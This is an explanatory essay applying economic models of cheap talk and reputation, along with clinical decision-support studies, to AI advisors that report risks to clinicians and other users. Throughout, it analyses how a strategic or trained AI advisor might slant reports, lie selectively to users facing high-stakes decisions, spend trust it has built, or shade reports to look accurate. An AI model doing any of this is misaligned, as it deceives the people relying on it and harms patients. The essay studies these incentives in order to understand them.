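# How AI advisors lose and game credibility with the people they advise

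## What an advisor's credibility consists of

An AI advisor is a system that reports on a risk or recommends an action and leaves the decision to someone else. People who consult the same advisor repeatedly form an opinion of it, and that opinion governs how they take its next report. Economists have studied the same relationship between human experts and their clients since the early 1980s. They work out when an expert gains by slanting a report, and how much the client's memory of past reports deters the expert from doing so. Much of what they found also applies to software, though some of their terms need to be used carefully.

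### A clinic with an AI advisor

In a clinic, for example, an AI might read each patient's record and report either "high risk" or "low risk" of serious deterioration within a week. The clinician reads each report and decides whether to refer that patient to hospital before seeing the next. Here the AI is the advisor and the clinician is the decision maker, or user.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, built into its medical records system. The tool uses OpenAI's GPT-4o to check each visit at points such as diagnosis and prescription. It shows green for no concerns, yellow for advice that the clinician may open or ignore, and red for a pop-up that the clinician must acknowledge before continuing, but the clinician still makes the decisions. The study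 covered 39,849 visits, and independent physicians who rated a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it.

For the imaginary clinic, some round numbers help. One patient in five is in real danger, with a 40% chance of deteriorating. The rest have a 5% chance each. The advisor can tell the two groups apart. An honest advisor reports what it finds, while a strategic one reports whatever pays best. Suppose that alarms pay, so that the strategic advisor flags every endangered patient and half of the others too. Suppose also, for now, that a referral does not change whether the patient deteriorates. On average the two advisors then leave these records:

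| Per 100 patients | Honest advisor | Strategic advisor |
|---|---|---|
| "High risk" reports | 20 | 60 |
| – patient deteriorates | 8 | 10 |
| – patient stays well (false alarm) | 12 | 50 |
| "Low risk" reports | 80 | 40 |
| – patient deteriorates (miss) | 4 | 2 |

Even an honest advisor that correctly warns patients of a 40% risk produces more false alarms than correct warnings, because six in ten of those patients stay well.

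Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If everyone at the clinic takes "high risk" to mean a 40% chance, the honest advisor is calibrated, since 8 of its 20 flagged patients deteriorate. The strategic advisor overstates risk, because only 10 in 60 (17%) of its flagged patients do. An advisor that reported "12%" for every patient would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone tell risky patients from safe ones. Conversely, *Perioperative risk scores*, an article on predicting the risks of surgery, notes that a model can separate risky patients from safe ones and still get the absolute risks wrong, for instance by giving nearly 100% to a group in which 75% have the event.

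### Cheap talk, and how little it may convey

The advisor's reports are cheap talk, since it can send "high risk" as easily as "low risk" and nobody can prove at the time which report was true. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) explains why such messages can still be informative: people respond to talk, and a misinformed listener may do something that hurts the speaker too. Its example is a job applicant who knows her own ability. If a job beyond her ability would make her miserable, she has no reason to lie and the firm can believe her. If she wants the demanding job whatever her ability, she will claim to be able in either case, and the firm learns nothing. Credibility therefore depends on whether what the speaker wants the listener to believe changes with the truth. An advisor whose reward depends on patients getting the right care is like the applicant who wants a job that suits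 her ability, while one that earns a fee for each referral is like the applicant who wants the demanding job regardless.

A trained advisor "wants" more referrals if its training or deployment favours reports that lead to referral, meaning that versions that produced such reports scored higher, or stayed in use longer, than versions that did not. This does not imply a conscious motive. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) says that an aim such as maximising revenue "need not be malicious or explicitly designed", and that training a model on human approval may be enough to instil one. What the advisor "believes" is the estimate it would give if nothing depended on the answer.

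*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2019) defines a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false. This definition suits machines fairly well because it leaves out intentions. Deception, by contrast, depends on the audience. A message is deceptive if the speaker could expect it to leave the listener further from the truth than another available message would. Under this definition, an advisor cannot deceive a clinician who ignores it.

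Most advisors share only some of their users' interests. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows how this limits what they can credibly report. Suppose an advisor sees a risk anywhere between 0 and 100%, and always does best if the clinician it advises acts as though the risk were somewhat higher. Exact reports can't be credible, because if the clinician took "30%" at face value, an advisor that saw 20% would report 30%, the clinician would start to discount, and the advisor would inflate further. A report that only places the risk in a broad band can be credible, because the advisor can exaggerate only by naming a higher band, which may overshoot what it wants. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024) works through the standard case, where all risks are equally likely and losses grow with the square of the error. Each band must then be wider than the one below it by four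 times the gap between the two sides' preferred actions. With a gap of 5 percentage points, at most three bands fit, with cuts near 13% and 47%. With a gap of 10 points, at most two fit, split at 30%. From 25 points upwards there is only one band, so the report conveys nothing.

That last state, in which messages carry no information, is called babbling. It can occur even when interests are perfectly aligned. If the clinician ignores every report, the advisor loses nothing by sending noise, and if the advisor sends noise, the clinician is right to ignore it. Farrell and Rabin think this outcome is absurd between people who share a language and have no reason to lie. They argue that real listeners start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it.

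### Reputation and one step of Bayes' rule

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the listener knows exactly how biased the speaker is, but the clinician has to infer the advisor's bias from its record. The advisor's reputation is the clinician's current belief about its type, which here is the probability that it is honest. Suppose the clinician starts out 80% sure that the advisor is honest and knows how each type behaves. The advisor then reports "high risk" and the patient stays well.

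Bayes' rule weighs each possibility by how often it would have produced what the clinician just saw. An honest advisor produces a false alarm for 12 patients in 100, a strategic one for 50. So

probability honest = (0.80 × 0.12) / (0.80 × 0.12 + 0.20 × 0.50) = 0.096 / 0.196 ≈ 49%.

One false alarm lowers the advisor's reputation from 80% to 49%. If the patient had deteriorated after the alarm, the reputation would still have fallen, to 76%, because the strategic advisor raises more alarms of every kind. A "low risk" report would have raised it to 89%, whether or not the patient then deteriorated, because this clinician suspects only exaggeration and neither type of advisor ever knowingly reports an endangered patient as safe. A clinician who doubted the advisor's ability would interpret a miss quite differently.

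Credibility is how far a report moves the user's belief or action. Without any report, the clinician puts a patient's risk at the average, 12%. When the advisor's reputation is 80%, a "high risk" report raises that to 30%. After one false alarm, the same report raises it to only 22%. If the clinician refers patients at 25% or above, a single false alarm is enough to stop a "high risk" report from leading to a referral.

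### Losing credibility and gaming it

An advisor loses credibility when users stop listening, rightly or wrongly. It games credibility when users listen more than its reports deserve. Both can happen in the clinic above. If the advisor was honest, the clinician trusts it less for no good reason and will fail to refer the next patient it flags, whose risk is 40%. If it was strategic, the clinician is right to trust it less, since the patients it flags have an average risk of 17%. In that case, it gamed its credibility earlier, when its reputation was 80% and its alarms raised the clinician's estimate to 30%.

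There is good evidence that people ignore real advisors. *Engaging Hospital Staff to Identify Levers for Adoption of Clinical Decision Support* cites earlier research which found that clinicians ignore or override between 49% and 96% of computer alerts. Many of those alerts deserve to be ignored, but most of the alerts at Penda did not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports a later randomised trial of AI Consult in which experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and rated 92% of them definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%, and the experts considered only 28.4% of these choices justified.

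This looks like credibility wrongly withheld, but a clinician may believe an alert and still find it hard to act on. Some at Penda wrote up their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicines. The trial also found no significant difference in treatment failure, which occurred in 2.2% of patients with the tool and 2.0% without (adjusted odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so it is unclear how much ignoring the advice harmed patients.

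Credibility can also rise for reasons that have little to do with the advice. Penda's main measure of success was the share of visits "left in red", where the last check still showed a red alert. Korom and colleagues report that in the first month, clinicians who saw the alerts did only slightly better on this measure than colleagues whose alerts the system logged but never displayed. Managers then coached clinicians, showed them how they ranked against their peers, and praised those who used the tool well. The share left in red then fell substantially. Penda had judged the alerts to be good, so this probably helped patients, but the same campaign might have lowered the share as much with a worse tool.

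A user's following or approving of advice is weak evidence of its quality. Reliance is how often or how strongly a user follows the advisor, and it is appropriate when it tracks how good the advice is. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) separates over-reliance, or accepting incorrect advice, from under-reliance, or rejecting correct advice. A user can do both. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an AI gave correct advice in 75% of trials and participants overrode it in 30.5%. Most of the overrides were mistakes, since participants rejected correct advice in 20.8% of all trials and incorrect advice in 9.7%. They therefore relied appropriately in about 64% of trials, and would have reached 75% by accepting all the advice. Explanations combined with more detailed advice raised appropriate reliance from 61.8% to 66.9%, but only because people followed the AI more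 often. They got no better at telling good advice from bad, and following the AI more often would have hurt them if it had usually been wrong.

### What an assessor asks first

An assessor can learn a good deal from an advisor's circumstances before reading any of its reports, starting with whether it is rewarded for being followed, looking accurate, or being chosen over a rival.

Medical advice systems are often rewarded for being followed. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* presents a 56.55% acceptance rate as a main result of its prescription-checking system. Chen, Chokshi and colleagues (2020), in *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm*, built acceptance into the training itself. Their hospital's records system reminded clinicians about shingles vaccination so often that they mostly ignored the reminders.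 The team trained a model to predict which reminders a clinician would respond to, and suppressed those with low scores. The training labels recorded whether the clinician had interacted with the reminder or ordered the vaccine, not whether the patient would have benefited. In a six-week pilot, the model suppressed 44% of reminders while weekly vaccine orders held steady (326 with the model on, 331 with it off). This worked for a reminder that was mostly noise, but if the same method were applied to warnings about dangerous drug combinations, it would hide the ones that clinicians habitually and wrongly dismiss.

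An advisor that gains by looking accurate instead has an incentive to give reports that make it seem well informed, which are not always those that best convey what it knows. The effect of rivalry between advisors is harder to judge. Wolitzky shows that two advisors reporting on the same case can keep each other fully honest, provided the user can respond to any disagreement with an action that both advisors dislike. He calls that assumption "not necessarily" realistic, and a clinic that picks whichever product its staff prefer does not meet it.

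The assessor also needs to know which of the advisor's errors users see. The imaginary clinic learned what happened to every patient. In practice, if a flagged patient gets treatment and stays well, it is hard to tell whether the alarm was false or the treatment worked. A patient whom the advisor called "low risk" may fall ill at home and go elsewhere. Penda phones patients after eight days, and 38.5% of those in the study's AI group responded. Chen and colleagues could not measure how clinicians would have answered the suppressed reminders. These gaps matter because a bad report damages an advisor's credibility only if users find out it was bad. *Cheap talk and credibility* (Sah, Moore and MacCoun, 2013) compared the idea that confidence simply makes advisors more credible with the idea that overconfidence backfires once others find out. Its first study favoured the second idea, which offers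 little reassurance when users can't discover the errors.

Finally, credibility depends on how much future use matters to the advisor. An advisor that will be used for a long time has something to lose from a false report, but it also has a reason to build trust that it can exploit later. These incentives can differ between the vendor and the model. A vendor with a contract to renew has a stake in future use, but a model whose training scored each answer separately does not, unless developers also chose between versions by how many users came back. Penda designed AI Consult so that it could swap in a different model at any time, so clinicians' trust attaches to the tool and carries over to each new model.

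## An advisor that gains by being followed: building trust and spending it

An advisor that users will consult for years can protect its reputation or use it to profit from a lie. Economists worked out when each choice is better for the advisor, first when lies are always discovered and then when they can be mistaken for honest errors. They also found that even an advisor that wants exactly what the user wants may misreport to avoid looking biased.

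### Friends, enemies and the size of the stakes

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, considers a user who repeatedly consults the same advisor without knowing whether it is a friend or an enemy. A friend wants the user to decide correctly and always tells the truth, while an enemy wants the user to decide wrongly. Some decisions matter more than others, and after each one the user learns whether the advisor's report was true. The advisor is never mistaken, so a single false report proves that it is an enemy, and the user ignores it from then on.

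A case with two decisions left shows how the enemy chooses when to mislead the user. Suppose the user is 80% sure that the advisor is a friend. Each decision depends on a yes-or-no fact, with both answers equally likely beforehand, and the user acts on some probability that the answer is yes. The user's loss is the stakes multiplied by the square of the gap between that probability and the truth (1 for yes, 0 for no), and the enemy gains whatever the user loses.

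At the second and last decision, the enemy lies because it has no later decisions to influence. A user who still trusts it at 80% puts a probability of 0.8 on the wrong answer and loses 0.64 times the stakes. A user who has already caught it lying ignores the report, acts on 0.5, and loses 0.25 times the stakes. Keeping the user's trust until then therefore gains the enemy 0.39 times the stakes of the second decision. Lying at the first decision, to a user who expects even enemies to be truthful there, would gain it the full stakes of that decision. So the enemy tells the truth at the first decision if the stakes there are less than 39% of those at the second.

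When the first decision matters more than that, the user grows wary. If every enemy lied at the first decision, a true report would prove that the advisor was a friend. An enemy could then gain 0.75 times the second stakes by telling the truth now and lying later to a fully trusting user, but only 0.60 times the first stakes by lying immediately to a wary one. It therefore lies for certain only if the first decision matters at least 1.25 times as much as the second (0.75/0.60). Between those two thresholds, it has to randomise between lying and telling the truth.

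A true report does nothing for an advisor's reputation when the stakes are so low that even an enemy would tell the truth, because a friend and an enemy would both have sent it. Reputation rises only when an enemy might have been tempted to lie. A long record of correct answers about routine prescriptions is therefore weak evidence of how the advisor will act in the one case where an enemy would gain by lying.

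People do not seem to reason this way. *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust* (Ettinger and Jehiel, 2021) tested a game of this kind in the laboratory over twenty periods, one of which counted more than the others. Some receivers faced a human sender who gained from their mistakes, and others faced a computer that always told the truth. About 25% of the time, human senders told the truth until the important period and then lied, which earned them more than the other tactics people tried. Most receivers who had not yet been lied to took no special care in the important period. Ettinger and Jehiel can explain the results by assuming that three quarters of the players reason coarsely, judging a sender by how often it lies overall and ignoring when it lies.

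### Lies that pass for mistakes

The enemy in Sobel's model can profit from lying only once, because the first lie exposes it. But real advisors also make honest mistakes. *Using Privileged Information to Manipulate Markets* (Benabou and Laroque, 1992) extends Sobel's model to insiders and financial gurus whose private information is good but imperfect. When a guru's tip turns out wrong, investors cannot tell whether the guru lied or was unlucky. An opportunist can therefore manipulate prices repeatedly without investors ever fully finding out.

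Suppose an advisor reports whether pairs of drugs are dangerous together, and the user later learns the right answer every time. An honest advisor errs in 10% of cases. A strategic one has the same knowledge but also lies in 20% of cases, chosen at random, by reporting the opposite of what it believes. It is right when it tells the truth and its belief is correct (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72), or when it lies about a mistaken belief (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which makes 74% in all. By Bayes' rule, each correct report multiplies the odds of honesty by 0.90/0.74, or about 1.22. Each error multiplies them by 0.10/0.26, or about 0.38. From even odds, the advisor's reputation moves like this:

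| Record so far | Odds of honesty | Probability honest |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 1.00 | 50% |
| 1 correct | 1.22 | 55% |
| 3 correct | 1.80 | 64% |
| 5 correct | 2.66 | 73% |
| 5 correct, 1 error | 1.02 | 51% |
| 18 correct, 2 errors | 5.01 | 83% |
| 15 correct, 5 errors | 0.16 | 14% |

One error cancels about five successes. An honest advisor still gains credibility over time, because it makes nine correct reports for every error. The last two rows are close to what each type would typically produce in twenty reports. On average, an honest advisor needs about 37 reports to reach 95%, and the strategic one falls to 5% after about 28.

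Those figures assume that the user has correctly guessed how often a strategic advisor lies. An advisor that was right 83% of the time would keep its reputation roughly steady under this test, so it could lie in about 9% of cases without losing credibility. A user who suspected such mild lying could test for it instead, but would then need about four times as many reports to become 95% sure that an honest advisor was honest. The count also gives every case the same weight, however important it is. A strategic advisor that lied only about the most important fifth of cases would have the same 74% record as one that lied about a random fifth, but would do far more harm.

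An experiment on financial advice gives similar evidence. In *The Way People Lie in Markets*, Tergiman and Villeval (2020) compared lies that investors could detect afterwards with lies that remained deniable. When sellers could build reputations, they told fewer detectable lies but no fewer deniable ones. AI risk reports are often deniable in this sense. If an advisor puts a patient's risk at 40% and the patient stays well, that single outcome cannot show whether the advisor believed the risk was 40% or 10%.

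### Why a well-meaning advisor distorts its reports

In both of these models, the good advisor tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, asked what happens if the good advisor, like the bad one, can choose what to report. His good advisor means well, in that it wants the same decisions as the user, now and later, but it will misreport if that helps. His bad advisor always wants to push the user's decisions in one particular direction. Morris gives the example of a social scientist who isn't racist but has concluded that affirmative action is a poor remedy for racism. If she says so, the policy maker will think she is more likely to be racist and discount her advice on other subjects. She may therefore recommend a policy she thinks is wrong so that the policy maker will still listen to her later.

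An AI advisor suspected of raising too many alarms loses reputation when it warns. Suppose danger and safety are equally likely, and the advisor's evidence points the right way 75% of the time. The user thinks the advisor is equally likely to be well-meaning or biased, and a biased advisor always warns. If a well-meaning advisor reports its evidence truthfully, an all-clear raises the advisor's reputation from 50% to 100%, because a biased advisor never sends one. A warning lowers it to 20% if no danger follows and to 43% if danger does follow, so even an advisor that knew the danger was real would lose reputation by warning of it.

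Whether the advisor warns anyway depends on how much the future matters. In this example, which has one later decision, truthful warnings remain worthwhile until that decision matters about twelve times as much as the present one. An advisor that people consult daily has far more than twelve decisions ahead of it, so together they could pass that limit. But a longer future also gives truthful reports more time to build a good reputation, and Morris finds the overall effect mixed. He shows by example that useful advice can still break down when the well-meaning advisor is extremely patient.

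Communication can break down completely. If well-meaning advisors withhold some warnings, users infer that the remaining ones come mostly from biased advisors, and they respond less. Withholding a warning then does less harm, because users would hardly have acted on it, and the biased advisor gains little by giving one. When the future matters enough, this continues until the reports carry no information.

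Keeping track of advisors' reputations can help or hurt users. In Morris's model, it leads a biased advisor to slant its reports less and helps users learn which kind of advisor they have, but it also leads well-meaning advisors to withhold information. Any of these three effects can dominate. The harm also depends on what users suspect. In Sobel's model, the bad advisor wants the opposite of whatever is right, so truthful reports never look suspicious and a good advisor has no reason to avoid them. The harm is also smaller when an advisor values telling the truth for its own sake. An AI trained to report its best estimate whatever the consequences would be closer to that case than one trained to be as useful as possible over many consultations.

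Morris's user keeps listening, however sceptically. *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) lets users walk away, and finds that fear of a bad reputation can then destroy the whole value of the relationship. In its example, a mechanic serves each customer once, and customers can see which repairs earlier customers got. Half the cars need a new engine and half need a tune-up, and only the mechanic can tell which. A well-meaning mechanic wants each car to get the right repair, while a bad one always replaces the engine.

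Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to both the motorist and a well-meaning mechanic, the wrong one is worth –3, and not hiring is worth 0. A bad mechanic is right half the time, so hiring one is worth –1 on average, and motorists will hire only if they are at least 50% sure of an honest repair. They start out 90% sure that the mechanic is well-meaning. If well-meaning mechanics repair honestly, each new engine halves the odds that the mechanic is well-meaning, so the motorists' confidence falls to 82%, then 69%, then 53%. A fourth new engine in a row would lower it to 36%, and motorists would stop hiring the mechanic.

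So if the fourth car really needs an engine, a mechanic who cares enough about future customers will do a tune-up instead. The fourth motorist can foresee this and stays away. A third engine replacement would therefore end the business, which gives the mechanic the same reason to avoid it. The same reasoning applies to each earlier customer, back to the first. For a very patient mechanic, the relationship is worth almost nothing, even though a well-meaning mechanic and a motorist would both gain from honest repairs.

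Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2008), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, worked out when this problem arises. Users must be able to stay away, and everything the advisor does to attract them must carry some risk of looking like the behaviour of a bad type. Letting motorists see whether past repairs worked removes the problem only if that information is perfectly accurate. A high enough initial probability that the advisor is a type that always acts honestly, rather than strategically, can also remove it. Ely and Välimäki also show that the losses can be avoided when everyone has long-run objectives. A motorist who came back with many cars might keep hiring the mechanic after four engines to learn more, whereas a one-time customer has no reason to pay for information that only later customers will use.

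### How a good reputation makes self-serving advice safer

The reputations discussed so far were for good intentions. Schottmüller (2016) argues in *Too good to be truthful* that a reputation for competence can have the opposite effect on behaviour. In his model, an adviser recommends one of several options. One option suits the client, and one pays the adviser a bonus. The client doesn't know which is which, and finds out only afterwards whether the recommendation was suitable. A competent adviser has useful but imperfect information about what suits the client, and an incompetent one has none. The client may end the relationship after each recommendation.

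The more competent an adviser seems, the less a bad recommendation damages its reputation. Suppose there are ten options, and the client expects a competent adviser to be right 80% of the time and an incompetent one 10%. A bad recommendation multiplies the client's odds that the adviser is competent by 0.20/0.90. A client who was 50% sure of the adviser's competence is now 18% sure, while one who was 99% sure is still 96% sure. An adviser that starts at 99% can therefore recommend the bonus option several times before the client doubts its ability, which gives it more reason to do so.

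Clients who understand this can't rely on evidence of incompetence to deter a trusted adviser from giving bad advice. They have to dismiss the adviser with some probability whenever it gives bad advice, even though they still believe it is competent. Schottmüller finds that the expected length of the relationship has an upper limit, however good the adviser's reputation. Adviser and client would both do better if the adviser could bind itself to report truthfully. His real-world example is Jack Grubman, a Wall Street analyst who recommended AT&T shares as part of a scheme to get his children into a prestigious preschool. The US securities regulator banned Grubman from the industry for life in 2003. A year later, a company's share price rose after it hired him as a consultant, which suggests that investors still thought he was competent.

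A reputation for truthfulness can also become strong enough to exploit. *Reputation for a Degree of Honesty* (Mathevet, Pearce and Stacchetti, 2022) studies a sender that always wants users to take the same action, such as a health agency that wants people to take precautions whether or not the risk is high. This is close to an AI advisor that gains whenever users follow its warnings. When the agency's reputation is very high, it warns every time, and the public still believes it. At lower reputations it randomises between honest and false reports, and mostly tells the truth less often as its reputation improves. Morris's bad advisor also lies most of the time when its reputation is very high, but unlike the agency, it does the same when its reputation is very low, because one more report will hardly change the user's mind.

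Mathevet and colleagues also describe how much a sender that puts a high value on future payoffs can exaggerate and still be followed. If the public thinks the sender might be a type that exaggerates by a fixed, tolerable amount, the sender can do almost as well as if it had publicly committed to the most profitable amount. In the clinic with the imaginary advisor, where the clinician refers patients at a risk of 25% or above, the most profitable amount is to flag the 20 endangered patients in every 100, who each have a 40% chance of deteriorating, and 15 of the 80 others, who each have a 5% chance. On average 8.75 of those 35 patients would deteriorate (20 × 0.40 + 15 × 0.05), which is exactly 25%, so a clinician who knew about the exaggeration would still refer them all.

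### How well this fits an AI advisor

These models involve one advisor with one record. A single AI advisor may serve thousands of people, most of whom see only their own cases. It then has thousands of separate reputations. If one user detects a lie, the advisor loses only that user's trust, so it risks little by lying selectively. Sobel's enemy had to wait for an important decision, but an advisor with many users can find someone facing one every day, lie to that person, and stay truthful with everyone else.

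If users share their records, they learn faster, and one exposure damages the advisor's credibility with all of them. In the drug example, 37 clinicians with one report each could together learn about as much as one clinician with 37 reports, but only if the errors are independent. They may not be. If every clinician asks the same model about the same unusual pair of drugs, it will probably make the same mistake each time, and the clinicians will learn little more from 37 reports than from one.

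Sharing raises the value of the advisor's reputation, which restrains a biased advisor but, as Morris's result shows, also gives a well-meaning one more reason to hold back warnings that would look bad. The risk is probably greatest where many one-time users choose an advisor by its public record, since they resemble the mechanic's customers. A hospital that uses the same advisor for years can keep listening after a run of alarms while it finds out whether they were justified.

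Users' trust attaches to the product, so it carries over when an update replaces the model that earned it. In *The Market For Reputations As An Incentive Mechanism*, Tadelis (2001) studied a market in which firms' names can be bought and sold. He found that a good name does not reliably end up with the better agents, because they can't outbid the worse ones. A developer can give a new model the old name without bidding at all, so users have even less reason to assume that a familiar name means a similar model. They could protect themselves by going back to even odds that the model is trustworthy after each update, but that would discard useful information if the new model is much like the old one.

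A fresh start also changes what a reputation is worth. An advisor trained to care about its future, and facing a reset at a known date, would be like Sobel's enemy at the last decision. In Schottmüller's model, a known final date makes advice worthless from the start, because the client would dismiss the adviser before the last period, then before the one before that, and so on. *Bad Reputation Under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) gave the mechanic's customers a limited memory. If they remembered only a few recent repairs, the mechanic had no reason to fear a bad reputation, but they also never learned enough to change their decisions. With a longer memory, that fear returned and did damage again. Sperisen found no fixed length of memory that let customers learn something valuable without tempting the mechanic to distort.

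Occasional replacement at unknown times may be healthier. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Reputation in Markets*, a lecture on firms that choose whether to make an effort, a long run of good results can make a firm's reputation so secure that slacking no longer hurts it. If customers think a worse firm might have taken over, they stay alert, and the good firm has a reason to keep working. By analogy, users who know that a vendor sometimes changes the model without notice should never become completely sure of the model. This can discipline the vendor only if users notice when the advice gets worse.

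All of this assumes that later consequences affect something in the system. They affect a vendor with a contract to renew, but not a model whose training scored each answer separately. If developers scored whole sequences of consultations instead, the model's horizon would be about as long as the sequence, and losing trust near the end would lower its score very little.

A model that does not plan ahead can still end up with a track record like that of Sobel's enemy. Suppose its training rewarded it for being followed, with larger rewards in more important cases, but penalised every error equally. Training would then favour truthful reports in minor cases and slanted ones in important cases. The risk of losing users' trust would not deter the model, because its training never included that loss.

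## An advisor that gains by looking accurate

An advisor may gain by misreporting even if it has no stake in what its users decide. A forecasting service might keep its clients only if its predictions look good, or a developer might keep whichever version of a model seems most knowledgeable to testers. Honest reports often aren't the best way to earn a reputation for accuracy, because the report that best conveys the advisor's evidence may not be the one most likely to turn out right.

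### Why reports lean towards what users already expect

*Reputational cheap talk* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2006) sets out the standard model. An expert privately receives a signal (evidence about the state of the world) and sends a report to the user. The user later learns the true state, compares it with the report, and updates their belief about the expert's ability. The expert cares only about that belief. More able experts receive more accurate signals, but at the start neither the expert nor the user knows how able the expert is.

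In the simplest version there are two states, danger and safety, and two matching signals. An expert of ability t gets the correct signal with probability (1 + t)/2, so an expert of ability 0 is right half the time and an expert of ability 1 is always right. Nobody knows t, so what matters is its average value, E. Suppose the user takes every report to be truthful. The expert's reputation then rises if the report matches the outcome and falls if it doesn't, by the same amounts whether the report was "danger" or "safe". The expert therefore does best by reporting whichever state is more likely given its signal, and will always report its signal truthfully only if each signal makes the matching state more likely.

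Let q be the probability of danger before any signal arrives. By Bayes' rule, a danger signal makes danger the likelier state if

q × (1 + E)/2 > (1 − q) × (1 − E)/2,

which simplifies to q > (1 − E)/2. The same calculation for a safety signal gives q < (1 + E)/2. Truth-telling therefore requires a prior between (1 − E)/2 and (1 + E)/2. The lower limit is the advisor's error rate and the upper limit is its accuracy, so an honest warning pays only if danger is more common than the advisor's mistakes.

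Suppose the danger has a base rate of 5% and the advisor is right 90% of the time, so that E = 0.8. The base rate then falls outside the limits of 10% and 90%. A danger signal raises the risk from 5% to about 32% (0.045/0.140). That may be more than enough to justify a precaution, but an advisor who says "safe" still has a 68% chance of being right.

The effect on reputation is large. Suppose half of all such advisors are right 98% of the time and the other half 82%, which gives the same average of 90%. A correct report raises the probability that an advisor is one of the better ones from 50% to 54%, and an incorrect one lowers it to 10%. After a danger signal, this probability averages 24% if the advisor warns and 40% if it says "safe". Both figures are below 50% because, when danger is this rare, the worse advisors receive danger signals about three times as often as the better ones, mostly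 by mistake.

An advisor that always says "safe" would also look better to anyone who simply counted correct reports:

| Per 1,000 cases | Reports its signal | Always says "safe" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct warnings | 45 | 0 |
| False alarms | 95 | 0 |
| Misses | 5 | 50 |
| Correct reports in all | 900 | 950 |

Medical triage, where emergencies are rare, is an obvious setting in which to look for this pattern.

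When an expert can receive only two possible signals, it can lie only by reporting the opposite of the one it received, so it will tell the truth over a fairly wide range of priors. Real evidence usually varies in strength, which lets an expert shade its report slightly. Ottaviani and Sørensen prove that truth-telling then fails "generically", meaning it can occur only in special cases that a tiny change in prior beliefs or payoffs would eliminate.

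Suppose a river usually peaks at 3 metres. An advisor's evidence points to 5, but its evidence is often wrong, so its best estimate is 4. If it reports 4, users who assume it reports its best estimate can infer that its evidence pointed to 5. They will then judge the advisor by how close 5 was to the actual peak. The advisor expects a peak of about 4, so it would look better informed if users thought its evidence had pointed to 4. It can make them think so by reporting 3.5, which would have been its best estimate in that case. If its evidence pointed to an unusually low peak, it would shade its report upwards in the same way.

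The direction of the lean depends on how the evidence arises, but in their main examples the advisor leans towards what people expected beforehand. Exceptions include questions on which people have no prior expectation, so no answer is safer than the one the advisor's evidence supports. They also include questions with countless possible answers where the advisor's evidence is either exactly right or worthless, because any answer other than the one it found would almost certainly be wrong.

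### What users can still learn

Users who understand these incentives will not take reports at face value, and an advisor's best report depends on how users interpret it. In equilibrium, where each side correctly anticipates the other, an advisor that is 90% accurate can convey nothing about a danger with a 5% base rate. At a base rate of 30%, several equilibria are possible. The advisor may report truthfully, send reports that carry no information ("babbling"), or pass on two thirds of its danger signals and report the rest as "safe".

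Users learn even less when evidence varies in strength. Ottaviani and Sørensen's *Professional advice* (2006) shows that an advisor in a model of this kind can convey at most two distinct messages. Users can learn which way the evidence points but not how strongly. Even if the advisor states risks to the nearest percentage point, users would be right to read them only as "higher" or "lower".

Rational users learn less from such reports than the advisor knows about the danger and its own ability, but they are not misled on average. As in the clinic, the reports can still be perfectly calibrated. The advisor gains nothing from users learning less, because its expected reputation after they update is the same as before.

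Asking several advisors in turn helps only up to a point. Suppose the base rate of danger is 30% and each advisor has independent evidence that is right 90% of the time. If the first two truthfully report danger, the probability of danger rises to 97%. A third advisor that has seen those reports will say "danger" whatever its own evidence shows, so its agreement adds no information, though it may look like further confirmation.

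### When an advisor knows how good it is

The advisor's incentives change if it knows its own ability and users don't. In the example with the 5% base rate, an advisor that knew it was right 98% of the time would put the risk at 72% after a danger signal. One that knew it was right 82% of the time would put it at 19%. If each reported the state it thought more likely, only the better advisor would warn. Users could then tell from a warning that the advisor was the better one, so the worse one would gain credibility by warning too.

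In equilibrium, the better advisor reports all its danger signals, and the worse advisor reports about a quarter of its own, even though it thinks danger is unlikely. A warning now means the risk is about 49%, so users learn something they could not have learned from an advisor that didn't know its own ability.

The incentive to exaggerate also exists when forecasters can report any value. Better evidence justifies moving further from the usual figure, so an extreme forecast suggests a well-informed forecaster. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if users expect each forecaster's honest best estimate, a forecaster who knows its own ability gains by moving further from the usual figure than its evidence warrants. But in equilibrium, users discount such claims and may be unable to distinguish the best-informed forecasters' strong views from weaker ones.

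An AI advisor is closer to this case if it can usefully estimate its own reliability on the question at hand, so whether it gains by caution or by exaggeration may vary by topic. This also depends on whether users can already see how reliable the advisor is, because if they can, it doesn't need to signal its reliability.

### A laboratory test

The theory is hard to test outside the laboratory because researchers can rarely see what an expert privately knew. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani (2022) avoided this problem in *Looking into Crystal Balls* by using balls with a coloured shell and a hidden coloured core. A reporter saw the shell of a ball and told an evaluator whether it was blue or orange. Half the time, the ball came from an informative urn, where shell and core always matched. Otherwise, it came from an urn where the shell revealed nothing about the core. The evaluator then saw the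 core and estimated the probability that the urn was informative. The higher the estimate, the more the reporter earned.

Either 60% or 80% of the cores were blue. Reporters who saw a blue shell had to report it, but those who saw an orange shell could call it blue. With 60% blue cores, a core with an orange shell is probably orange (67%), so truth-telling can be an equilibrium. With 80% blue cores, it is still probably blue (57%), and the only equilibrium is to call every shell blue.

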